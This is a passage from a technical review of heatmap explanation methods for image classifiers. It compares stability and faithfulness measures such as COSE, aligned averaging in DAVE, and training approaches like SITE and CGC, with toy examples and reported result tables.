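The edge detector would fail a test that also requires heatmaps to change when the classifier's predicted label changes. *COSE*, by Daroya and colleagues, combines two measurements. Consistency is the average similarity between the heatmaps of an original and a transformed image when the label stays the same. For rotations, shifts and flips, *COSE* first reverses the transformation on the new heatmap. Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity between heatmaps when the label changes, either because the image changed or because the classifier did.

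For similarity they use SSIM, a measure that compares the average level, the contrast and the pattern of two pictures. To get networks that give different answers, they saved copies at intermediate stages of training, which is less artificial than replacing weights with random numbers. The final score is the harmonic mean:

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

The harmonic mean is low if either measurement is low. A heatmap that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. The edge detector would score hardly any better, since replacing the network doesn't change its map.

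Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on four network designs, two of them convolutional and two transformers, each with two kinds of pre-training. They used five datasets, including CUB200, a collection of bird photographs in which many species look alike. The networks had seen the same kinds of transformation during training. These are COSE scores in per cent:

| Method | Overall | ResNet-50, birds | ViT-B/16, birds |
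|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66 | 44.01 | 64.80 |
| Blur IG | 63.23 | 58.63 | 59.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.33 | 60.05 | 60.42 |
| LIME | 60.11 | 55.50 | 58.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94 | 52.38 | 53.70 |
| Guided IG | 54.73 | 56.50 | 61.26 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59 | 40.74 | 56.65 |

Grad-CAM had the best score in 65% of the combinations of network and dataset, and the highest average consistency. It marks large areas, which helps when the picture moves but hurts when the answer changes, because it can mark the same broad patch on the chests of two different birds. SmoothGrad marks smaller details but is less stable. Daroya and colleagues conclude that consistency and sensitivity often conflict and that new methods should balance them.

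Methods that balance consistency and sensitivity differently can get nearly the same combined score. A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 would score 64%, and one with a consistency of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.6 would score 65%, although the first would be far more stable.

All seven methods scored higher on average for transformers than for convolutional networks. Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers capture the whole image better because attention connects distant patches. They also found that larger rotations and shifts hardly affected the scores, whereas Tětková and Hansen saw correlation fall steeply. The studies used different networks, methods and similarity measures, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

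COSE doesn't test faithfulness directly, since it rewards any change in the heatmap when the answer changes. A program could show the edges in the top half of the picture whenever the label is "flamingo" and those in the bottom half whenever it is "ibis". Its heatmaps would score well on both measurements but wouldn't show what evidence the classifier used.

### Does stability cost faithfulness?

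Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness. If the model is robust, its explanations are stable without becoming less faithful. For other models, smoothing makes the explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, and their experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network support the theory.

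A classifier with one input x and output |x| shows the trade-off between stability and accuracy. Its slope is 1 at x = 0.1 and −1 at x = −0.1, so the gradient changes sign between two nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad averages the slope over random noise added to the input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, it gives about 0.08 and −0.08, which is far more stable but doesn't match the slope at either point.

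Yet SmoothGrad describes larger changes fairly well. Starting from 0.1, moving x up by 1 gives an output of 1.1 and moving it down by 1 gives 0.9, so the direction hardly matters. So whether smoothing makes a heatmap less faithful depends on the size of the changes the heatmap is supposed to describe.

Instability can itself be a sign of unfaithfulness. The 2019 paper *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* measures infidelity, the error in using a heatmap to predict how the output responds to changes in the image. It proves that if the explanation varies much more than the model does around an image, the infidelity must be large for some image nearby. This is because if the classifier responds to changes in almost the same way at two images, two very different heatmaps can't both predict those responses well.

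Reducing sensitivity may improve an explanation or make it worse. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties of explanations, cites a proof that smoothing increases faithfulness under certain assumptions, but also evidence that averaging over a region can reduce it drastically. According to the review, minimising sensitivity alone leads to the same explanation for every input.

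*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly lowered the scores of some heatmap methods on the usual faithfulness tests but clearly raised them on versions of those tests designed to be robust to noise. The paper suggests that the unsmoothed heatmaps had fitted fragile features or artefacts. If the classifier uses those features, though, a faithful heatmap should include them.

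### Medical images

Doctors may use a heatmap to decide where to look more closely or even where to take a biopsy, so stability matters in medicine. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods on four convolutional networks and four transformers, using photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They reduced the images' contrast, compressed them as JPEGs or added speckle noise. None of these changes moves anything in the image, so the heatmap should stay where it is.

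They compared heatmaps by SSIM, by ordinary distance and by a new measure called agreement, which first averages each map over squares of 3 by 3 pixels. Suppose two heatmaps mark one pixel each, right next to each other. The marks don't overlap at first, but after averaging each covers nine pixels, six of which overlap, so the agreement is 0.67. Tětková and Hansen's correlation does not allow for small shifts like this.

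The measures often disagreed about which method was best. These are results for skin lesions with reduced contrast, which hardly affected the networks' accuracy:

| Network and method | Agreement (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Grad-CAM++ | 0.90 | 0.89 | 23.07 |
| VGG16, SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.77 | 6.02 |
| ViT, AttnLRP | 0.80 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
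| ViT, LibraGrad | 0.88 | 0.76 | 36.60 |

AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for transformers, and Repetto and colleagues applied LibraGrad to transformers too. For VGG16, Grad-CAM++ is better on agreement and SSIM but much worse on distance. Distance depends on a heatmap's scale and the size of its marked area, so scores may be worse for methods that mark broad regions.

JPEG compression changed the heatmaps more, but it also lowered the ViT's accuracy on skin lesions from 93% to 80%. Repetto and colleagues averaged over all test images, including those where the model's diagnosis changed and the heatmap arguably should have changed too, so the JPEG results are harder to interpret than the contrast results.

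Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, report that two tests of faithfulness, deletion and insertion, contradict each other on medical images too. They used images of colon tissue, skin and blood cells, as well as the ordinary photographs of CIFAR-10, and attribute the contradiction to the unnatural images that removing pixels creates. The plain gradient did best on their own test, which adds a faint copy of the heatmap to the image and measures how far the accuracy falls.

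The test behind that result favours the gradient by design, because no small step of a given size changes the output more than one along the gradient. The result still shows that how well a method scores depends heavily on the definition of faithfulness, since the plain gradient was one of the two least stable methods in Tětková and Hansen's study.

### When an unstable heatmap is correct

Tětková and Hansen conclude that nobody should rely on heatmaps to approve networks for important tasks until the heatmaps become more stable. But their results don't show that the unstable heatmaps were wrong, because a network's probability can stay constant while the evidence it uses changes. For example, a heatmap that correctly showed g switching from the bright pixel to the faint one would look unstable in their test.

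Dividing by the stability of the probability doesn't solve this, because g's output is perfectly stable. The pixel-flipping scores don't help either, since Tětková and Hansen computed them only on the original photographs.

One remedy would be to run pixel flipping on the transformed photograph twice, once with the new heatmap and once with the old heatmap moved to match. For g and the shifted image (0, 0, 3, 1), blacking out the new heatmap's highest-ranked pixel lowers the output from 6 to 0, while blacking out the moved heatmap's highest-ranked pixel changes nothing, so the new heatmap is the faithful one. If flipping pixels in the moved heatmap's order had lowered the output faster, the problem would more likely have been in the attribution method.

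## Averaging heatmaps over moved copies of the image

If a heatmap doesn't move with the image, one fix is to average the heatmaps of many moved copies. A program moves the image, computes a heatmap for the moved copy and moves that heatmap back. It repeats this for other moves and takes the mean. Moving each heatmap back preserves position information, which the invariant averages of Crabbé and van der Schaar lose.

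For a symmetry group G, this aligned average is

ē(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ e(gx)

where e is any heatmap method, the sum runs over all transformations g in the group, and g⁻¹ undoes g.

SmoothGrad (2017), an early related method, averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image. The copies are not moved, so their heatmaps need no alignment. Augmented Grad-CAM (2020) uses moved copies and combines their coarse heatmaps into a finer one.

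### Exact for a full group, approximate for small moves

Suppose we first transform the image by h, another member of the group. The average then runs over g⁻¹ e(ghx). Write k for gh, which makes g⁻¹ equal to hk⁻¹. As g runs through the group, k also equals each member exactly once, and therefore

ē(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ h k⁻¹ e(kx) = h ē(x)

The aligned average is exactly equivariant. The proof assumes nothing about the heatmap method or the classifier, so the result applies widely, but it also holds for heatmaps that explain the classifier poorly.

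In the first section, a badly chosen baseline, (0, 1, 0, 0), spoiled the integrated gradients of a classifier that sums the squared pixels. Averaging over all four shifts of the image (0, 3, 1, 0) nearly repairs them:

| Shift of the copy | Heatmap of the copy | Heatmap moved back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 8, 1, 0) | (0, 8, 1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, −1, 9, 1) | (−1, 9, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1, 0, 9) | (0, 9, 1, −1) |
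| 3 | (9, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 9, 0, 0) |
| Mean | | (−0.25, 8.75, 0.75, −0.25) |

A black baseline would have given (0, 9, 1, 0), so every score is now within 0.25 of that.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 cyclic shifts, too many to average over routinely. Practical methods instead average over a few dozen small random moves. These moves do not form a group, so the average is only approximately equivariant.

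The classifier f(x) = 4x₁ depends only on the first pixel of the ring, so its gradient is (4, 0, 0, 0) for every image. Averaging over shifts of −1, 0 and 1 gives (1.33, 1.33, 0, 1.33), also for every image. If the image shifts one place to the right, an equivariant heatmap would become (1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 0), but the averaged heatmap stays the same. The cosine similarity between these two heatmaps is 0.67, compared with 0 before averaging.

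The improvement comes from copies that the two averages share. Two of the three copies of the shifted image are also copies of the original, so the averaged heatmaps agree to that extent whatever the classifier does. The overlap disappears when the image moves farther than the range of the average.

### How DAVE computes a heatmap

DAVE, the method that Wróbel and colleagues published in February 2026 for vision transformers, combines aligned averaging with a change to the gradient. They write each layer of the network as

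F(X) = L(X)X + B

where X holds the numbers that describe the patches, B is a constant, and L(X) is a linear operation whose weights depend on X. In an attention layer, for example, L(X) mixes the patches according to the attention weights, which the network computes from the patches themselves. Differentiating gives two terms:

derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L(X)) X

The first term, the effective transformation, is what the layer does to this particular input. DAVE drops the second term, the operator variation, which describes how the layer's weights would change if the input changed slightly.

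The two terms can have opposite signs. Many transformers use the GELU function, F(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −1, the effective transformation is Φ(−1) = 0.16 and the operator variation is −0.24, so the total derivative is −0.08. Multiplying the input by the effective transformation gives −0.16, which equals the output, but multiplying it by the total derivative gives 0.08.

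Wróbel and colleagues drop the variation because it can be large and erratic even when the effective transformation hardly changes. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). At x = 1, the effective transformation is 1.01 and the variation is about 5.6. The variation then swings between roughly −10 and 10 as x changes by a few thousandths.

DAVE computes the effective transformation of a whole network by running the network as usual and treating the attention weights and other input-dependent factors as constants when it computes the gradient. It does this for 50 copies of the image. It adds noise to each copy, mirrors it with a probability of one half, rotates it by up to 20° in either direction and shifts it by up to 10% of its width and height (about 22 pixels). Pixels that move off one side reappear on the other. DAVE then reverses the mirroring, rotation and shift in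 each of the 50 results, averages them and multiplies the mean by the image.

The noise is stronger than the word suggests. For ordinary transformers, each copy is

(1 − t)x + √(1 − (1 − t)²) ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and t is a random number between 0 and 0.5. At t = 0.5, the copy contains half the image plus 0.87 times the noise. Wróbel and colleagues found that varying the strength in this way worked better for these networks than noise of a single strength.

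They chose the range of rotations by testing three transformers on 6,000 ImageNet photographs. Within 20° of upright, the probability of the label changed comparatively little. Their theory also requires the moves to be small, and mirroring is not a small move. Since networks commonly train on mirrored photographs, mirroring probably does little harm unless the picture contains text or something else with a fixed direction.

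The paper's theorem about the average shows that averaging preserves any part of the map that was already equivariant and never increases the map's overall size, but it does not guarantee that the non-equivariant part shrinks by any particular amount. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that removing that part completely would require a uniform average over a full group.

### DAVE's own results

The main evidence for DAVE concerns localisation. In one test, Wróbel and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and measured how much of the heatmap's positive score for a class fell on the right photograph. A heatmap that marked everything equally would get 25%. In another, they measured how much of the positive score for a single photograph fell inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object. These are the results in per cent:

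| Network | Grid, input times gradient | Grid, best competing method | Grid, DAVE | Box, best competing method | Box, DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 32.67 | 58.40 | 60.19 | 80.82 | 78.60 |
| DeiT-B | 30.25 | 55.47 | 63.52 | 79.62 | 82.23 |
| DeiT-III-B | 30.01 | 53.84 | 65.76 | 81.94 | 82.43 |
| DINO-B | 33.28 | 49.99 | 51.33 | 82.26 | 83.38 |

The grid test is more informative because a map that outlined all four photographs would fail it. DAVE scored highest on every network in this test, by a wide margin on two. Averaging over noisy copies does not by itself explain the lead, since SmoothGrad does that and scored only between 30% and 34%. DAVE also improved on the built-in explanations of B-cos transformers, which are designed to be interpretable, raising one network's grid score from 79.67% to 84.00%.

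The paper tests faithfulness by blacking out pixels, lowest-scoring first, and tracking the probability of the label. DAVE's curves stayed flattest on the two networks shown in the main text, so the pixels it ranked low had little effect on the prediction. The paper plots these curves but doesn't report the area under them. Removing the least important pixels first is also a weak test of detail, because any heatmap that covers the object and leaves out the background will do fairly well.

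The evidence for stability is even weaker. The paper gives one example, a picture turned by 5° and moved by 20 and 8 pixels, and reports no equivariance score. DAVE's moves span about 45 pixels in each direction and 40° of rotation, so the two versions of that picture share roughly 40% of their possible copies. Because of this overlap, some of the agreement between their heatmaps would appear for any classifier.

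Wróbel and colleagues use only example images to show the separate effects of dropping the variation, adding moves and adding noise. Their only numerical finding about the averaging itself is that using more than 50 copies brought no further improvement in their tests. Computation grows in proportion to the number of copies, so a DAVE heatmap takes about 50 forward and backward passes.

### Measuring what averaging adds

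*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports some of the missing numbers. It describes the backward computation of a heatmap as a game between two players, who take turns as the path through the network meets positive and negative weights. With its default settings, the game reproduces the α2β1 rule of relevance propagation. In transformers, the method treats attention weights as constants, as DAVE does.

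This framework offers aligned averaging as an option, using 50 copies of the image without added noise. Each copy is rotated by up to 10° in either direction, shifted by up to 5% of the image's width and height, and mirrored with a probability of one half. Because these moves do not form a group, the paper does not claim that the result is exact.

Since the averaging is optional, it is possible to see what it does on its own. These are the results for the default game on a ViT-B/16 transformer, using 565 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the objects:

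| | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the heatmap on the object (higher is better) | 0.509 | 0.520 |
| Share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels on the object (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) | 6.97 | 7.72 |
| Removing whole squares (lower is better) | 4.854 | 4.864 |
| Largest change under noise (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.170 |
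| Seconds per image | 0.10 | 4.93 |

Averaging made the heatmaps slightly better at finding the object and clearly worse at pixel flipping. The results were similar on Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs, where the pixel-flipping score rose from 2.67 to 3.06.

Yet the score for removing whole squares, 39 pixels wide, hardly changed. Averaging may leave the ranking of regions intact and blur the ranking of pixels within them. The pixel-flipping score may also have worsened partly because of the test itself. A speckled heatmap spreads the removed pixels over many patches, which disturbs a transformer more than removing the same number of pixels in one place. The loss of faithfulness is therefore probably smaller than the difference in scores.

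The "largest change under noise" also doesn't test how the heatmaps respond when the image moves. Neither paper reports how well its averaged heatmaps follow a shifted or rotated image, although averaging should make them do so.

*Playing the Network Backward* also tested 54 combinations of DAVE's settings on 50 validation photographs and chose the best for localisation and, separately, the best for faithfulness. Both chosen combinations used mirrored copies and the strongest noise, with no rotations or shifts. A second search, on 556 validation examples from Pascal VOC, also led to settings without rotations or shifts. These results cast some doubt on DAVE's presentation of small spatial moves as central, though neither criterion measured whether heatmaps moved with the image.

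With these settings, DAVE did worse than AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers. On the ImageNet photographs, 49% of DAVE's heatmap fell on the object, compared with 64% of AttnLRP's. DAVE's pixel-flipping score was 7.37, and AttnLRP's was 6.43. In the tests by Wróbel and colleagues, DAVE had done better than AttnLRP on the same type of network.

Differences in scoring and tuning could explain the reversal. Wróbel and colleagues counted only positive scores and used AttnLRP's default settings, while *Playing the Network Backward* counted negative scores by their absolute value and tuned AttnLRP too. DAVE's advantage in localisation seems to depend on these choices.

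### The average is the gradient of another model

For plain gradients, we can say exactly what the averaged heatmap describes. Define a second model that averages the classifier's outputs over the moved copies:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx)

By the chain rule, the gradient of f(gx) with respect to x is gᵀ∇f(gx). If every move is orthogonal, gᵀ equals g⁻¹, and

∇f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ gᵀ∇f(gx) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹∇f(gx)

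The right-hand side is the aligned average of the gradient heatmaps. The averaged heatmap is therefore the exact gradient of the averaged model f̄, not of the original model f. The proof does not require the moves to form a group, so it also holds for 50 random moves if f̄ averages over the same 50 copies. Similarly, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a model that averages its outputs over noisy copies of the image.

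A rotation by 7° is only approximately orthogonal, and resizing is not orthogonal at all.

The classifier f(x) = 4x₁ shows how different the two models can be. Averaging its gradient over all four shifts of the ring gives (1, 1, 1, 1), the gradient of a model that adds up all the pixels. Here are both models for the image (1, 0, 0, 3):

| | Classifier | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 4x₁ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ |
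| Gradient | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Input times gradient | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Output with the first pixel black | 0 | 3 |
| Output with the fourth pixel black | 4 | 1 |

The outputs are equal, but the averaged heatmap hides the classifier's dependence on one position by giving most of the credit to the fourth pixel, which the classifier ignores.

### When the difference matters

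Suppose many training photographs of horses carry a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner, and the classifier has learned to rely on it there. DAVE mirrors half of its copies, which moves the watermark to the lower right corner. In the others, a rotation of 20° moves the corner of a 224-pixel image by about 55 pixels. The classifier will fail to detect the watermark in many of these copies, so the watermark will score much lower in the averaged heatmap than in the heatmap of the original.

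Someone checking the classifier for this kind of shortcut could miss it. The classifier would still depend on the corner, which is one reason Jiao and colleagues change the classifier instead of the heatmap. But if the classifier recognised the watermark anywhere in the picture, moving the watermark would make little difference and the average would still show it.

A wide spread in the classifier's outputs over the copies is a warning sign that f̄ is a poor stand-in for f. Checking the spread takes little extra computation, because the program has to compute those outputs anyway. For f(x) = 4x₁ and the image above, the outputs are 4, 12, 0 and 0, so f̄ approximates f poorly.

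A narrow spread is less conclusive. The classifier g(x) = 2x₂ + 6x₄ from the first section gives 6 for both (0, 3, 1, 0) and its copy shifted by one place. Averaging the gradient over these two copies and multiplying by the image gives (0, 3, 3, 0) instead of the correct (0, 6, 0, 0), because the average mixes the evidence from two placements of the object.

If the classifier is nearly invariant for every image, including partly covered ones, the difference matters much less. When no move changes the output of f by more than δ, the outputs of f and f̄ differ by at most δ, and their occlusion scores differ by at most 2δ. Both models then depend on almost the same pixels, in the sense most readers care about.

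Averaging can even help here. One example is the sum of squares with the small ripple, 0.01 sin(1000(x₂ − x₃)), from the section on exactly invariant classifiers. For the image (0, 1, 1, 0), the gradient was (0, 12, −8, 0), but without the ripple it would be (0, 2, 2, 0). Averaging over all four shifts gives about (−1.1, 3.1, 0.9, 1.1), which raises the similarity to the ripple-free gradient from 0.20 to 0.79. The averaged gradient is a better guide to what happens when a pixel changes noticeably.

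### Why DAVE needs its own check

The proof covers plain gradients, which DAVE does not average. Because DAVE leaves out the operator variation, its map is generally not the gradient of the classifier or of f̄, so it is not guaranteed to be faithful to either. The equivariance proof still applies to the average because it holds for any map.

The missing term can contain real evidence. As a toy version of attention, let the first pixel decide whether the network reads the second:

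f(x) = σ(10x₁ − 5) x₂

where σ is the logistic function. For the image (1, 2), the factor σ(5) is 0.993 and the output is 1.99. These are the scores for the two pixels:

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Effective transformation times input | 0 | 1.99 |
| Input times gradient | 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Occlusion with black | 1.97 | 1.99 |

Blacking out the first pixel reduces the output almost to zero, but the effective transformation gives that pixel no credit. Adding noise and averaging cannot change this, because the pixel's weight is zero in every noisy copy. The plain gradient gives it only slightly more credit, since the factor is already close to its maximum.

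*Playing the Network Backward* states that its method has this limitation. The method explains how relevance flows given the network's attention weights, but not why the network assigned those weights. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the computation of the attention weights, which may partly explain its better faithfulness scores.

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps by replacing the network's weights with random ones. *Playing the Network Backward* repeats this test but keeps the trained values of some weights, including those that produce the attention. The rank correlation between heatmaps before and after the replacement was 0.18 for DAVE, about 0 for the plain gradient, and 0.45 for the default game without averaging. Part of DAVE's remaining similarity probably comes from multiplying by the image, which is the same in both cases.

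### Are grid patterns artefacts?

Wróbel and colleagues also want to remove the grid-like patterns mentioned in the first section. They accept that the components behind these patterns contribute to the network's behaviour, but object that patterns which hardly vary between images can dominate a heatmap without explaining the individual prediction.

The ring shows both sides of this. Suppose a network cuts it into patches of two pixels and always weights the first pixel of a patch three times as heavily as the second, which gives f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄. The gradient is (3, 1, 3, 1) for every image, a grid pattern. The object is a pair of bright pixels:

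| | Before the shift | After a shift of one |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Input times gradient | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 1) |
| Input times gradient, averaged over shifts of 0 and 1 | (0, 2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2) |

Before the shift, the right half of the object contributes 3 of the 4 points, and afterwards the left half does. This change occurs in the network itself, as occlusion would confirm, but which half gets more credit depends only on where the object lies on the grid. The average heatmap is more useful for learning which parts of the object matter, but someone studying why the network is sensitive to one-pixel shifts needs the grid pattern as evidence.

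The pixel-flipping results suggest that some of the fine detail in real heatmaps is of this second kind, because the scores got worse when averaging removed it. But the results do not separate grid patterns from other fine detail.

Averaging over all the shifts within one patch is enough to remove a pattern that repeats with every patch, as in the table. For f(x) = 4x₁, the same two shifts give (2, 0, 0, 2), which still shows that the classifier depends on inputs near one place. With 16-pixel patches, shifts of up to 15 pixels without rotations or mirroring should remove the repeating part and blur a watermark's position only slightly. This follows from the formula for plain gradients, but neither paper reports a test of it.

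Equivariance may also be possible without averaging. *HiLRP* (2026), another form of relevance propagation for transformers, derives it from the propagation rules for rearrangements of the pixels, such as cyclic shifts. A faithful heatmap cannot be equivariant for every classifier, because the correct gradient of a classifier that computes 4x₁ stays the same when the image shifts.

*HiLRP* tests the method on a trained Swin transformer, shifting the image by whole windows, the blocks of patches within which Swin computes attention. These shifts changed the network's computation slightly, by 0.07 on the paper's measure. The rank correlation between the method's heatmaps was about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map, and the method's correlation fell as the change in the network grew. An aligned average over the full group of shifts would have hidden that change, because it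 stays perfectly consistent however much the network changes.

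## Training classifiers so that their heatmaps move with the image

Averaging heatmaps does not change the classifier, so a classifier that depends on a watermark in the corner still depends on it. Several groups have instead trained classifiers to give consistent heatmaps. They hope that a network whose heatmap follows the object will also base its prediction on the object, wherever it is. Whether that happens depends largely on how the training computes the heatmap.

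### SITE, a classifier with a built-in heatmap

Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, describe SITE, a classifier that computes its heatmap on the way to its prediction. An ordinary network, ResNet-18, first turns the image into features z. For CIFAR-10, these form a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 10 numbers in each. For each class i, a second network called a generator turns z into a prototype wᵢ of the same size. Then

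score for class i = wᵢ · z

heatmap for class i = wᵢ ⊙ z

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The entries of the heatmap add up to the score, so SITE has the completeness property of integrated gradients. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. For the simpler MNIST digits, SITE skips the first network and uses the pixels themselves as z.

On the ring of four pixels, the image (0, 3, 1, 0) and the prototype (0, 2, 1, 0) give the heatmap (0, 6, 1, 0) and a score of 7. If the image shifts one place to the right and the prototype shifts with it, the heatmap becomes (0, 0, 6, 1) and the score is still 7.

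Training teaches the generator to move the prototype in this way. The program rotates each training image by up to 90° in either direction, shifts it by up to half its width, and minimises

L = classification loss + λ Σᵢ D[T⁻¹wᵢ(Tx), z(xᵢ)]

Here wᵢ(Tx) is the prototype for the transformed image, xᵢ is an untransformed training image of class i, and D is the binary cross-entropy, which measures how badly the two grids match. Wang and Wang set λ to 5. After the program reverses the transformation, each prototype should resemble the features of upright members of its class. For a 7 turned by 40°, the generator must therefore produce every other digit turned by 40° as well.

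This loss doesn't compare heatmaps directly. The heatmap also depends on z, which moves exactly with the image for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 subsamples the image.

Wang and Wang measured the cosine similarity between the new heatmap and the moved original, ignoring the parts of the frame that the transformation left empty. They also applied other heatmap methods to SITE and to an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same transformed images. These are the average similarities on CIFAR-10:

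| Heatmap method | On SITE | On ordinary ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| SITE's own heatmap | 0.886 | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| Deconvolution | 0.859 | 0.772 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.783 | 0.817 |
| Gradient | 0.717 | 0.693 |

On SITE's network, SITE's own heatmap is hardly more stable than Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM was less stable on the ordinary network, so the training seems to matter more than the built-in explanation.

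On untransformed CIFAR-10 images, SITE reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the ordinary network. On Food-101, a harder collection with 101 kinds of food, Wang and Wang report 63.91% for SITE and 64.04% for the ordinary network. SITE needed about 30% more parameters on Food-101.

The generator makes the prototype from all of z, and the heatmap does not show what the generator used. Wang and Wang nevertheless consider the heatmap faithful because the prediction is computed from it. But any classifier can be rewritten in SITE's form. For example, if the prototype is the image multiplied by g(x)/‖x‖², where g(x) = 2x₂ + 6x₄ as in the first section, the score is exactly g(x). The heatmap is then (0, 5.4, 0.6, 0) for the image (0, 3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 5.4, 0.6) for the shifted image (0, 0, 3, 1).

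This heatmap is complete and moves exactly with the image, but for the shifted image it assigns 90% of the credit to a pixel that does not affect g's output. Wang and Wang's training does not rule out such a solution.

SITE also cannot explain a classifier that is already in use, because it is a new architecture that needs training from scratch.

### Penalties on ordinary classifiers

Other methods keep an ordinary network but penalise it during training when its heatmap doesn't move with the image. In *Visual Attention Consistency Under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2019), Guo, Zheng and colleagues fed an image and its transformed copy to two branches of a network and penalised differences between their heatmaps. *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency* (2021) used the squared difference between Grad-CAM maps to learn from unlabelled images.

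A similar penalty helps with weakly supervised segmentation, which means learning to label every pixel from images that have only whole-image labels. Many methods start from a class activation map, a grid of scores whose average is the network's score for the class. When people label the pixels by hand, the labels move with the image, so training on them teaches equivariance. Whole-image labels do not. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, therefore add the penalty

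‖e(Tx) − T e(x)‖₁

which sums the absolute differences between the two maps. They scored the result by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area that they cover together. On Pascal VOC, the penalty alone raised the average IoU from 47.43% to 49.90%. Adding a module that spreads scores between similar-looking pixels raised it to 55.08%.

In early experiments, Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to two maps that had both passed through this module. The network soon assigned every pixel to the same class, since a uniform map incurs no penalty. They solved this by comparing the refined map of one image with the unrefined map of the other.

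Their goal is also segmentation rather than explanation. A segmentation map should cover the whole dog, even if the classifier needs only the head. The refined map may therefore be better for segmentation but less faithful to the classifier.

Two methods from the University of Maryland apply penalties to Grad-CAM maps to make classifiers easier to explain. *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations* (Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2021) introduces the first, GC. It places a photograph in a random cell of a 2 by 2 grid and fills the other cells with photographs of other classes. The heatmap for the first photograph's class should stay the same within its cell and be zero in the other three. This covers changes of position and surroundings, but not flips or rotations.

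The second method, CGC, uses scaled, cropped and flipped images. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, minimise

Lᵢ = −log( exp(s[Tᵢe(xᵢ), e(Tᵢxᵢ)]/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s[Tᵢe(xᵢ), e(Tⱼxⱼ)]/τ) )

where s is the cosine similarity, τ is 0.5, and j runs over all images in the batch. The loss is low when the moved heatmap of an image resembles the heatmap of its transformed copy but not the heatmaps of other images. In a batch of 32, a network that gives every image the same uniform heatmap has a loss of log 32, about 3.47. If each heatmap moves perfectly and overlaps with none of the others, the loss is 1.65. CGC lowered it from 3.15 to 2.64 for a ResNet-50.

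The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and the share of the heatmap inside the box that annotators drew around the object, in per cent. The last column uses cMWP, a method that traces the prediction back through the network's positive connections and played no part in the training:

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Grad-CAM in box | cMWP in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.13 | 54.77 | 74.78 |
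| GC | 74.40 | 59.42 | 75.08 |
| CGC | 74.60 | 71.75 | 75.50 |
| CGC without other images' heatmaps | 74.80 | 39.84 | not reported |

The last row shows the collapse to uniform heatmaps again. Without the other images in the loss, the heatmaps spread over the whole picture.

CGC's gain is 17 points under Grad-CAM but only 0.7 points under cMWP. This seems to show that the training mainly changed the Grad-CAM maps, although Pillai and colleagues count it as evidence that the improvement carries over to another method. If the cMWP maps are accurate, the ordinary network already relied mostly on the object, so the training had little to correct.

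### Training on regions that sustain the prediction

Jiao and colleagues argue that making gradient-based maps agree may not make the network rely on consistent evidence, because the maps may not show the evidence it uses. So their July 2026 method uses an occlusion-like search called LIMA.

The search divides the photograph into regions, 16 during training, and begins with a black image. At each step, it reveals the region that most increases the sum of three scores:

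- The consistency score is the probability of the predicted class when the network sees only the revealed regions.
- The confidence score measures how certain the network is of its answer for the revealed regions.
- The collaboration score is 1 minus the probability of the predicted class when the revealed regions are black and the rest of the photograph is visible.

The search stops when the consistency score reaches 0.7, giving an ordered list of regions that are nearly enough for the prediction by themselves. Because it picks the best next region at each step, it does not always find the best set. Its score is at least about 63% of the best possible if each region adds less when more regions are already visible, but Jiao and colleagues don't assume that real networks meet this condition.

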